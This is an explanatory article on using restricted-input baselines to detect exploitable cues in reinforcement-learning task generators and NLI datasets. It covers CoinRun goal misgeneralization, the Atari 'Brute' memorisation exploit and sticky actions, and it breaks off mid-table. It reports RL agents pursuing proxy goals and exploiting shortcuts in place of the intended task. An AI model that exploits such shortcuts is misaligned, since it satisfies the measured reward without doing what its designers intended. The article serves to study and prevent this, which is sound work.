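# Restricted-input baseline agents as detectors of exploitable cues in task generators

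## Where the test comes from and what it asks

A restricted-input baseline is a machine-learning model trained from scratch with a specific part of its input removed, to test whether a task requires that part. If the restricted model still scores well, the task contains a shortcut. The method became common in natural language processing around 2018 as a check on labelled text datasets. It also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. There, researchers usually check a task generator, which is a program that samples the levels, starting states, goals and instructions for training. The generator may accidentally produce a feature (a cue) that predicts the rewarded choice, and the learner can then succeed without doing what the designer intended.

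### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, a simple video game, illustrates how such a leak works and most of the terms needed to describe it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to measure how well a trained program performs on levels that were not used in training. The *agent* is the program that learns. It controls a character who starts at the far left of a level. At every time step the agent receives an *observation* of the game and chooses an action, such as a jump or a step to the right. In *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the CoinRun agent's observations were images of 64 by 64 pixels. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. *Reward* is the number that training pushes the agent to increase. CoinRun gives a fixed reward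 for touching the coin and none for anything else. An *episode* is one attempt at one level, and it ends when the character touches the coin, hits an obstacle or uses up 1,000 time steps. The *generator* builds each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same level, and new seeds produce a practically endless supply of levels.

In the original game, the coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) kept it there while they trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible place, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps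 its skills in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

Ordinary training scores could not have revealed the problem, because "run to the right" and "fetch the coin" earn the same reward on every training level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such levels non-distinguishing. In two of its three games, every training method reached a high return (total reward in an episode) on these levels, regardless of how the agent behaved on other levels.

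Several measurements suggest that the coin's appearance hardly mattered to the trained agent. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Over 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on the original game, then trained a second network to switch control to an expert player when needed. When the second network received the raw image, it handed over control 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never without it. When it received only the first agent's internal features, it did so 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without. Trinh and colleagues infer that those features do not represent the coin. This evidence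 is indirect, but the result is hard to explain otherwise.

Behavioural results support the same conclusion. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) wrote a *CoinRun* script that only moves or jumps to the right, and it collected 55.50% of randomly placed coins. Their trained agent collected 59.13%, and they think its skill at avoiding monsters and lava plausibly accounts for the difference. The results of Langosco and colleagues fit slightly less well, since their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignores it would.

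An agent could be trained with the coin erased from its view but still present in the game, so that touching it still earns the reward. Langosco and colleagues did not train such an agent. Their "invisible coin" is only a reference rate, the share of test levels on which a player who ignores the coin would hit it by accident. The result of training a coin-blind agent is still easy to predict. It would have the same incentive to run right as an agent that sees the coin, and the same view of the hazards, so it should score about as well. That result would tell a designer, before they built any test levels with a displaced coin, that an agent can master the training levels without looking for coins.

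Whether this counts as a leak depends on the intended task. Cobbe and colleagues described the goal as collecting the coin at the end of the level, and running right is a good way to do that. It becomes a shortcut only if the designer wants an agent that fetches coins wherever they lie. The designer would then randomise the coin's position and expect the coin-blind agent to do worse, though not to fail completely, as the script's 55.50% shows. The useful measure is how far the agent scores above chance, where chance is the best score any agent with the same mask could reach on a generator without the cue.

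### Hypothesis-only models

Language researchers had already run the experiment that is hypothetical in CoinRun. Natural language inference is the task of deciding how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. The correct label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it might be either. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which holds more than half a million such pairs. Crowd workers saw a premise, taken from the caption of a photograph, and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label.

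A classifier that never sees the premise should be right only about one time in three on this corpus. "The man is sleeping" may follow from one caption and contradict the next, and the three labels are about equally common because the workers wrote one sentence for each. Always choosing the most frequent label gives 34.3% accuracy. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, and it reached 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a successor corpus with more varied sources, the same method reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for the most frequent label.

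The cues came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction quickly, people insert a negation, so "nobody" and "never" point to that label. To write an entailment, they make the premise more general, changing a dog to an animal. Neutral sentences tend to add a purpose or a cause and are longer, with a median length of 9 tokens, while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of this to the workers' instructions, whose worked example changed dogs in a field to "animals outdoors" for the entailment and added a purpose clause for the neutral sentence. Inspecting individual sentence pairs would not have exposed the cues, because every pair was correctly labelled.

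Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network scored 69.00% on SNLI. It did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of the ten datasets, and on one of those six, with 86.57%, it also beat the best published result for models that saw both sentences. On the other four it did no better than guessing the most frequent label. One of these four is a dataset about resolving pronouns, in which each hypothesis nearly repeats its premise. Poliak and colleagues expected this to favour a hypothesis-only model, but the network scored 49.95%, exactly the same as guessing the most frequent label.

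Poliak and colleagues also add a qualification that applies to agents: a model might label a hypothesis correctly by using knowledge of the world, which is arguably part of understanding language even if it is not inference from a premise. A score above the majority rate therefore shows that the model did not need the omitted input to reach that score, but someone still has to decide whether the regularity it used is an accident of data collection or a fact worth learning.

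*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses this approach, relying on a hypothesis-only model to identify examples that should count less when the main model trains. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) is more relevant to task generators because it replaced the crowd workers with language models. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human-written SNLI sentences scored 72% on held-out SNLI sentences and 88% on sentences written by GPT-4. Using a language model did not remove the cues and may have made them more regular, which is a reason for caution about any generator in which a language model writes the goals or instructions.

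### The recipe

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to use.
2. Reduce every example in the training set and the test set to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test the model on the reduced test set.

High accuracy at the fourth step implies that a model can solve the original dataset, to some extent, through unintended patterns. It doesn't identify those patterns, as Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) note in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of such methods. Finding them takes further work, like the word counts and sentence lengths above. Low accuracy implies only that this model found no exploitable pattern in the part of the input it was given. The model would miss a cue that appears only when both parts are present.

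The third step, training a model on the reduced input from the beginning, takes the most compute, but it avoids an ambiguity that arises when a model trained on the full input has part of that input blanked out at test time. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain the ambiguity in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. The model's predictions may reflect its reliance on the missing part, or only its behaviour on a kind of input it never saw in training.

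The restricted-input test has a different limit, which Elazar and colleagues also stress. The restricted model is a separate model, so its success shows that the data contain a shortcut but does not establish that a model with the full input uses it. In their own test, Elazar and colleagues replace the premise with one from another example and count how often the prediction changes. By that measure, reliance on the shortcut varies from dataset to dataset.

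CoinRun shows why a restricted agent's score should not be treated as a forecast of what the full agent will do. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random on just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin on the test levels. A coin-blind agent trained on the same mixture could still get an almost perfect score by running right, losing at most 2% of episodes. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, instead varied the coin's position within a chosen stretch of the level. Their accompanying page of videos, *coinrun videos*, shows that an agent learned to fetch the coin anywhere after training with it in the last 20% of the level, a stretch that a coin-blind agent could presumably search fairly well. In both cases the restricted agent would correctly reveal a cue that the unrestricted agent did not depend on. This is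 acceptable for someone who wants to repair a generator, because the cue is real and another training run might pick it up.

### What changes when the model acts

Unlike a classifier, which makes one guess per example, an agent has many time steps and can discover what the mask hides by moving around. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents to reach an object in a maze of 5 by 5 cells. A trained agent took 4 steps on average and a random agent took 96, but even the random agent usually reached an object before the episode timed out. Hiding the object would therefore have little effect on the success rate in such a maze, and only the number of steps would distinguish a goal-blind agent from a sighted one. They also placed an invisible object in the maze and found that agents stepped on it about 20% of the time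 on their way to the visible one.

Reward rules can penalize wandering. The maze task in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives +1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. An agent that reaches the goal on its fourth step scores 0.7, and one that reaches it on its thirtieth scores −1.9. If the rule counted only whether an agent reached the goal, these two agents, with the same masks, would get equal scores.

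An agent's inputs also depend on its own actions. A researcher can reduce a text corpus once and train every model on the same reduced set, but an agent produces its data by playing, so the mask must operate at every time step, between the game and the policy. Two agents with different masks will end up seeing different parts of the level. A coin-blind agent that keeps dying at the first pit, for example, never sees any cue beyond it. An agent with a memory can also infer much of the hidden information from consequences such as a door opening or a reward arriving.

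Reinforcement learning also requires the agent to find a reward. Every SNLI example comes with its label, but CoinRun gives no reward until the character touches the coin, which takes even an optimal player between 50 and 500 time steps. An agent that never reaches the coin by luck has nothing to learn from. Cobbe and colleagues point out that CoinRun levels vary widely in difficulty and so form a natural curriculum, in which the easy levels supply early successes. In a generator without easy levels, a restricted agent may score at chance because it never came across the reward, and a reader could easily mistake this for evidence that the generator has no exploitable cues.

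In the fourth step, the counterpart of a test set is a set of levels from seeds that the agent did not train on. Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels and noticeable overfitting even with 16,000. A restricted agent might do well on its training levels by recognising them individually, which reflects the size of the training set. Success on new levels is evidence of a cue that the generator produces repeatedly.

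### What to remove

The choice of mask determines which leak the test can find. If an agent succeeds without seeing the goal, as with the coin-blind player or a maze runner that cannot see its target, this indicates that the goal's identity or position is predictable from the rest of the level. Removing the instruction is the natural choice when a sentence specifies the task, such as a written command to a robot. If the agent still does the right thing, the scene probably allows only one sensible action, or one action is correct far more often than the others. Removing vision leaves the agent with the text and the record of its own moves, which is the nearest equivalent to withholding the premise. Feng and colleagues list visual navigation and question answering by a moving agent among the tasks in which such baselines had already exposed artifacts by 2019.

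The most severe mask leaves the agent only the time step as input. This open-loop agent can succeed only if a fixed sequence of actions works across episodes. In CoinRun, it would have to time its jumps without seeing the pits and monsters, which differ from seed to seed, so it would probably do badly on new levels, even though the coin-blind agent does well. Together, the two results would show that the cue is the coin's position, which is predictable, unlike the obstacles.

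A mask also includes whatever replaces the missing part, and a careless replacement creates a new cue. A black square painted over the coin would mark its position as clearly as the coin did, so the replacement has to match the surrounding background. Ramanauskas and Şimşek met this requirement in their mazes with black floors, where a black line was entirely invisible to the agent. They also found an unintended mask in the original maze of Langosco and colleagues. Shrinking the image to 64 by 64 pixels made the line-shaped goal disappear about half the time, so the supposedly unrestricted agent was partly goal-blind.

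## Computing chance for an agent that can explore

For a text classifier, the chance level is roughly the share of the most common label. An agent can open a door, see that it is the wrong one and try another, so its chance level also depends on how many attempts the episode allows.

In a simple example, the agent starts somewhere in a room with one door in each wall, and it earns a reward of 1 for opening the door named in its instruction. The Farama Foundation's *Go To Door*, a small grid game for reinforcement learning research, is a real task of this kind, with instructions such as "go to the red door". Suppose a flaw in the generator makes it name the door farthest from the agent's starting point in 70% of levels and each of the other three in 10%. Suppose also that the starting point and the colours vary, so that every colour and every wall is the target equally often. A designer who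 only counted the instructions would not find the flaw. The mask replaces the instruction with a blank string, so the goal-blind agent sees only the room, the doors and its own position.

### The definition

Call the generator G and the mask m. Let V(G, m) be the highest average return that any policy can earn on episodes from G when m hides part of its input. The policy may have a memory, so it can use whatever it has found out earlier in the episode. Let G₀ be a control generator that makes the same levels but draws the goal independently of everything the agent can see. The chance level is V(G₀, m), and the excess over chance is

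excess(G, m) = V(G, m) − V(G₀, m).

If the first door opened ends the episode, the goal-blind agent in G₀ gets one guess among four equally likely doors, so chance is 25%. In G, its best strategy is to walk to the farthest door, which is correct 70% of the time, or 45 percentage points above chance.

With k tries, the best goal-blind agent succeeds in k/4 of the episodes from G₀. In G, it tries the farthest door first, and each additional door it tries raises its success rate by 10 percentage points.

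| Doors the agent may open | Chance level (G₀) | Best goal-blind score (G) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 70% | 45 points |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 3 | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The generator is equally leaky in all four rows, but with four tries the leak no longer shows in the success rate, only in the number of doors opened. In G₀ the agent is equally likely to find the right door on its first, second, third or fourth attempt, so it opens 2.5 doors on average. In G the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4) = 1.6.

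This case is realistic. According to the Farama Foundation, an episode of *Go To Door* ends only when the agent declares itself done next to the correct door or when time runs out. A goal-blind agent could therefore declare itself done at each door in turn, and a leak would appear only in the time it took. The reward reflects that time, since a success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit).

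A reward that shrinks with time complicates the comparison, because the cue in this example points to the door that takes longest to reach. Suppose the nearest door takes a tenth of the step limit to reach and the farthest takes half, so that success is worth 0.91 at the nearest and 0.55 at the farthest. With one try, the best goal-blind agent in G₀ goes to the nearest door and earns 0.25 × 0.91, or about 0.23. In G it goes to the farthest and earns 0.7 × 0.55, or about 0.39. The excess is now only 0.16, although the cue is as strong as before. If the farthest door took nine tenths of the limit, the excess would be negative. Computing the excess separately for the return, the success rate, and the number of steps or attempts is therefore safer.

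### Building the control generator

A designer can usually build G₀ from G by replacing the goal after the level is complete:

1. Run G as usual to make the level and the starting position.
2. Discard the goal that G chose, and list every object in the level that could have been the goal.
3. Pick a new goal from that list, each with equal probability, using random numbers that played no part in making the level.
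4. Rewrite the instruction and the reward rule to match the new goal.
5. Check that the agent can solve the new episode.

The order matters because a generator may shape the level around the goal. If G puts the agent far from the named door, the first step keeps that layout, but after the third step the layout no longer carries information about the goal.

When instructions can name only objects in the level, a goal-blind agent can rule out everything that is absent. The chance level should include this advantage, which is not a leak because an instruction about an absent object would make no sense. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this limit by pairing grid levels of up to six rooms with instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When they drew instructions without regard to the level, the agent could carry out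 only 2.7% of simple sequences and 3.9% of instructions with alternative routes. When they restricted instructions to objects in the level, the figures rose to 83.4% and 84.8%.

Most of the remaining failures come from locked doors, for example when the only matching key lies behind the door it opens. In one-room levels every restricted instruction was solvable, but with six rooms and five-part instructions only 70% to 75% were. To check whether an episode is solvable, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues work out which objects the agent can reach, let it use a reachable key to open a matching door, and repeat. They have to track the different orders in which doors can be opened, because an agent that has already unlocked the green door can no longer obey an instruction to go to a locked green door.

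Skipping the check would produce false alarms. If a fifth of the episodes from G₀ were impossible, the goal-blind agent's best score there would fall from 25% to 20%, and a clean generator would appear to have a 5-point excess. The error is small when few levels are unsolvable. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper that introduced the Procgen suite, puts the share of solvable levels above 99% for each game but does not strictly guarantee this. At that rate, the error in the four-door task would be at most a quarter of a point.

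How the designer handles an episode that fails the check matters more. Suppose G locks every door except the named one. After the third step, the new goal is a locked door three times out of four. If the designer keeps redrawing the goal until the episode is solvable, the goal always ends up at the original door, so G₀ is a copy of G, including the leak, and the excess is zero. It is safer to discard the whole level unless the agent can reach every possible goal. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes such a check for a navigation game, requiring that all goals be reachable from all starting locations. This rule would reject every level in the locked-door example, and the designer would see at once that the locks give the goal away. If the rule rejects only some levels, G needs the same filter, or the comparison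 will mix the effect of the cue with a change in the levels.

### Why random actions are the wrong reference

Researchers often compare a trained agent with one that acts at random. This is a poor test for leaks, because an agent that doesn't know the goal can outperform random actions even when there is no leak. Suppose that in the one-try version a random agent wanders until time runs out in 60% of episodes and opens an arbitrary door in the rest. It scores 10%. A goal-blind agent that has learned only to walk to a door scores 25% in a generator with no cue. The 15-point difference comes from reaching a door more often.

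The random agent is also a poor baseline in the maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used to study colour and shape. It succeeds so often that other agents can barely improve on its success rate, but it takes 96 steps on average, which is slow for an agent that can explore. An agent that remembers where it has been can visit all 25 cells in at most 48 steps by walking every connecting corridor once in each direction. A goal-blind agent that averaged 40 steps would therefore easily beat the random agent without using any cue. Average step counts can also mislead. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that an agent that solves just over half the levels and gets stuck in the others could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, though they rarely saw this.

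A better reference is a competent policy that ignores the goal, like the one behind the invisible-coin rate that Langosco and colleagues computed for CoinRun. But that policy does not search. An agent that cannot see the coin but knows that it might be anywhere could also visit the platforms along the way, and would presumably touch the coin more often. The invisible-coin rate is therefore a lower limit on the chance level, and someone who treated it as the chance level could mistake thorough searching for a leak.

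### What a trained agent can prove

In the four-door task, a reader can work out V(G, m) by hand only because the example states the cue. In practice the cue is unknown, and a researcher has only the score J of an agent trained on G. That agent follows one of the policies available under the mask, so J can be at most V(G, m). If J is clearly above the chance level, V(G, m) must be too, and the generator has a cue. If J is at the chance level, there may be no cue, or the agent may have failed to learn it. For example, a goal-blind agent that never learned to compare distances would score 25% in the leaky generator, where the best goal-blind policy scores 70%.

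Trained agents fall short of the best policy in ways that are hard to predict. In theory, extra information can never lower the best achievable return, since an agent can always ignore it. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) gives a short proof along these lines. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019), a study of when to inspect ageing structures, gives a different proof of the same result for optimal policies. That proof relies on convexity, a property that the value of an optimal policy always has but the value of other policies may lack.

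In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control simulated bodies, giving some complete information and others only positions or only velocities. More often than not, agents with a memory and partial information did better than agents without a memory and with complete information, the reverse of the theoretical order. The two groups differed in their networks as well as their inputs, so the choice of network can outweigh the information that the mask removes. With the same total amount of experience, training on 256 parallel copies of a maze generally gave better results than training on 64. On one of the control tasks, widening the network from 32 to 64 and then 256 units also helped, with diminishing gains. An agent with a small network or poor settings could therefore score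 at chance despite a real leak.

The argument from J also assumes that the chance level is correct. If a researcher estimates it by training a second goal-blind agent on G₀, that agent's score is only a lower limit on the chance level. The first agent might then score higher because the second trained badly. Counting avoids this problem where it is possible, because with n equally likely goals and k attempts, no goal-blind agent can succeed in more than k/n of the episodes from G₀. Where counting is not possible, the researcher can at least train both agents with the same network, settings and amount of experience, and repeat each run several times.

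### How many episodes and how many agents

Two kinds of randomness affect J. The first comes from testing an agent on a limited number of episodes. If an agent's true success rate is p, the standard error of its measured rate over n episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 25% and n = 1,000 this is about 1.4 points, so an agent exactly at chance would usually score between 22% and 28%. An excess of 45 points would be obvious. If the named door were the farthest one in only 28% of levels, the excess would be 3 points, or about two standard errors, and it would be worth testing more episodes. With 10,000 episodes the standard error falls to 0.4 points. If the agent's success rate and the chance level are each estimated from 1,000 episodes, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points.

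Running more test episodes does not reduce the other source of randomness, the training run. The random seed sets the network's initial weights and the levels the agent meets, and agents that differ only in their seed can learn different things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels, with a yellow gem and a red line in place of the original target. Most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and navigated just as well. In a later experiment with 512 agents, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and it was still highly capable. A single goal-blind agent could likewise be one of the few that miss an obvious cue or one of the few that find an obscure one.

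Research on the statistics of reinforcement learning suggests how many runs are enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which 10 runs of one algorithm on a simple task produced several misleading confidence intervals. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the runs many times, and 30 gave an accurate average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) also recommends bootstrap intervals but warns that they are too narrow with only 3 runs.

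These recommendations concern an algorithm's typical performance, but the best run matters more when searching for leaks. Suppose 2 of 10 goal-blind agents discover the farthest-door rule and score 70%, while the other 8 stay at 25%. The average is 34%, a score that no agent got. The interquartile mean, a popular summary that drops the top and bottom quarter of the runs, would be 25% and would hide the leak. Every run gives a lower limit on V(G, m), so the two successful agents are enough to prove that the cue exists.

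However, picking the best run inflates its score. If 20 agents were exactly at chance and each played 1,000 test episodes, the highest score would average about 27.6%, nearly two standard errors above chance. The researcher can correct for this by testing the chosen agent again on new levels and reporting only the second score.

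## Atari games scored by replaying memorised actions

An agent can master a game without looking at the screen if the game always unfolds the same way. For several years this was true of one of the most widely used test beds in reinforcement learning. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues) introduced a platform that lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The program receives the screen and the score, and sends back one of up to 18 joystick actions.

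### Why every episode was the same

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how programmers worked around this by starting a number generator from a fixed value and advancing it once per frame, including during the title screen. A human player takes a slightly different time to start each game, so the generator had reached a different value when play began. Other games, such as *River Raid*, varied with the player's moves.

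Neither trick works against a program that presses the same buttons at the same moments. The platform also removed the remaining variation. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that the platform's code guarantees a single starting configuration for each game. The same sequence of actions therefore always produces the same screens and the same score.

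A deterministic Atari game is a task generator that samples the same episode every time, so the time step alone predicts the rewarded action. An open-loop agent, which ignores the screen, can repeat the recorded actions of any agent that sees the screen and earn exactly the same score. The best possible open-loop agent therefore scores as well as the best possible agent that sees the screen, whether or not any learning algorithm finds the right sequence of actions.

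### The Brute

Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm, the Brute, that exploits this directly. It stores a tree in which each node is a *history*: the full list of actions taken since the start of the episode, with the screen and reward that followed each one. Learning proceeds as follows:

1. Begin at the root of the tree, which is the empty history.
2. At each node, choose the action with the highest recorded value. Occasionally choose a random action instead, and do so less often at nodes with many earlier visits.
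3. When an action leads somewhere new, add a node for it and record the reward. One sample is enough, because the same action from the same history will always have the same result.
4. When the episode ends, go back along its path from the last node to the root. Set the value of each action to the reward it brought plus the highest value recorded at the node that followed.
5. Play again with the updated values.

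Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so any known action ranks above them. Suppose a game has three moves and two buttons, A and B, and the first episode is A, A, B, which earns 2 points. Working backwards, the Brute assigns 2 to each of the three actions, and it replays A, A, B until a random choice interrupts it. If that choice is B at the second move, the resulting history is new, so all its actions tie and the Brute picks among them at random. If it picks A and the episode A, B, A earns 5 points, the backward pass raises the value of the opening A to 5, and the Brute replays the new sequence from then on. If the episode earns nothing, the Brute returns to A, A, B.

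The Brute is not strictly an open-loop agent, because each history includes the screens. In a deterministic game this makes no difference, because the actions alone determine every screen and are enough to identify the node. The Brute also treats two histories that lead to identical screens as unrelated nodes, so nothing it learns at one carries over to the other. The screens do matter in a game with randomness, where the algorithm uses them to identify which of several possible outcomes occurred.

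### Scores with and without sticky actions

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning algorithms on five games. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from recent frames. Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST makes similar estimates by applying a linear formula to hand-designed visual features. Each algorithm played 50 million frames, and its score is the average over the last 100 episodes of training. The researchers ran DQN 5 times and the other two 24 times.

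They then repeated the experiment with *sticky actions*, where at every frame the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
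| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders and lost on the other three. Machado and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Bellemare and colleagues, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. That comparison used a different evaluation protocol, so the two results do not conflict, but the 45 of 55 figure may not hold under the later protocol.

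The three defeats are false negatives. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, DQN averaged 32.2 points, so at least one of its episodes must have scored that much or more. Replaying that episode's actions would have earned the same score, but the Brute ended up with 1.1. The likely reason is that it plays at random when it leaves a known path, and random moves rarely carry the chicken all the way across. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 Atari games, lists Freeway as one of only three with sparse rewards. Someone who ran the Brute on Freeway alone might have concluded that the game could not be won by memorisation.

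Sticky actions took away most of the Brute's score in every game. On Asterix it lost 96%, while DQN lost 11% and Sarsa 18%. Each change of action has a 25% chance of taking effect at least one frame late, so a sequence with 20 changes goes exactly to plan in only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of episodes. In these experiments the agents chose an action every five frames, so 20 changes can fit into less than two seconds of play. Once a delay alters the screen, the Brute is at a history it has probably never visited, and it has no information for choosing its next action. DQN can still choose sensible actions because a screen in which the character stands slightly to the left looks much like the screens it trained on.

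Sticky actions cause only short delays. With a choice every five frames, the chance that a new action never takes effect is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, and the average delay is a third of a frame. Machado and colleagues wanted sticky actions not to harm algorithms that don't depend on determinism, and DQN's scores roughly meet that aim. They preferred sticky actions to fixed random delays because the agent can still choose a different action during a delay. In *Q\*bert*, for example, if the character is about to jump off the edge of the pyramid, an agent under sticky actions can very likely cancel the jump in time, whereas under a random delay it has to wait until the delay is over.

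The sticky game is a control generator, in the sense used for the four-door task. It keeps the rules, graphics and scoring but breaks the link between the time step and the right action. The Brute's score on the sticky game is again only a lower limit on the chance level.

### Why random starts did not stop it

Researchers had tried milder remedies earlier. One began each episode with a random number of *no-ops*, actions that do nothing, usually between 0 and 30. Another began each episode from a state picked at random from a recording of human play. Machado and colleagues judge that Brute-like methods still perform well under both, although they give no scores for this.

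The game remains deterministic after the initial no-ops. With 0 to 30 no-ops there are at most 31 different starts, so the Brute has to learn at most 31 sequences instead of one. In the experiments above, 50 million frames were enough for about 2,800 episodes of the maximum length, or 90 for each start. The Brute can identify its start from the screens in its history, either at once or as soon as the games begin to look different. An agent that sees only the time step cannot do this and would have to play one sequence for all 31 starts, which is why Machado and colleagues credit no-ops with preventing the simplest form of open-loop control. No-ops do not prevent even this form in Freeway, where they have no effect on the game.

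Starting each game with a random number of no-ops is a reasonable check on a finished agent but a weak safeguard during training. Hausknecht and Stone tested a memorising agent, a neural network evolved on deterministic Atari games, with between 0 and 499 no-ops at the start. Its scores changed in all 61 games except Pitfall, where it scored zero with and without the no-ops. This agent met the random starts only after training, whereas the Brute learns as it plays and has time to store a separate path for each start.

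Hausknecht and Stone also compared the memorising agent with one evolved under slight randomness. Random starts hurt both agents. Replacing the chosen action with a random one severely hurt the memorising agent, even in only 0.5% of frames. Repeating the previous action hurt the memorising agent just as much but had very little effect on the other, so it was the best of the three methods for telling the two agents apart. Sticky actions work in essentially the same way.

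### A fixed sequence of levels

The Brute was built to exploit determinism, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary agent would do so without being pushed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* tests this. Its 16 games, including CoinRun, normally use a new level for every episode, but for this experiment the researchers fixed the order of the levels. Every episode began on the same first level, success led to the same second level, and failure ended the episode. They trained standard agents with a full view of the screen, using four random seeds per game and the easy difficulty setting.

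In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the same agents then played levels in random order, their scores collapsed, so they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. Agents with full input therefore do pick up this shortcut, though they may have recognised each level by its appearance rather than replayed actions blindly.

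Procgen games, like Atari games, are deterministic once a level has begun, but the large number of levels protects against memorisation. Agents trained on ordinary random levels needed as many as 10,000 of them before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones, far more than the 31 starting states available in Atari.

The Procgen researchers also ran a restricted-input baseline on every game, but they used it to set the bottom of each game's scoring scale. They trained a policy with its observations masked out and recorded its score as the one that is "trivially achievable". On the hard setting, the masked policy scored 5 out of 10 in CoinRun, 4 out of 10 in the maze game, and 0 out of 40 in BigFish, where the player must eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones. In CoinRun, the policy reached the coin in about half the levels without seeing the pits, which is more often than the obstacles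 would suggest.

These scores alone do not reveal a leak, since the smallest mazes have only 3 by 3 cells and a blind player can find the cheese there by wandering. The standard Procgen agents also have no memory. If the masked policy was built the same way, it could not count time steps and could learn only how often to press each button.

### Walking without looking

Open-loop success is not confined to video games, as later work on StarCraft battles with policies that see only the clock also showed. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tried it on simulated robots that earn reward mainly for moving forward. Their controller assigns each joint a wave. The desired position of joint *i* at time *t* is

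*a*ᵢ · sin(θ(*t*) + φᵢ) + *b*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is the size of the swing, *b*ᵢ its centre and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances at one speed while the leg swings and another while it supports the body. A search algorithm adjusts these few numbers to raise the total reward of an episode. Since nothing in the formula depends on the robot's state, a computer could work out every desired position before the robot moves.

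Raffin and colleagues compared the oscillators with several learning algorithms that receive the full observation, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), both standard choices for such tasks. They trained each algorithm for a million steps with ten random seeds, and also ran the oscillators a second time with three million steps.

| Simulated robot | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget | PPO | SAC |
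|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 796 | 4,514 |
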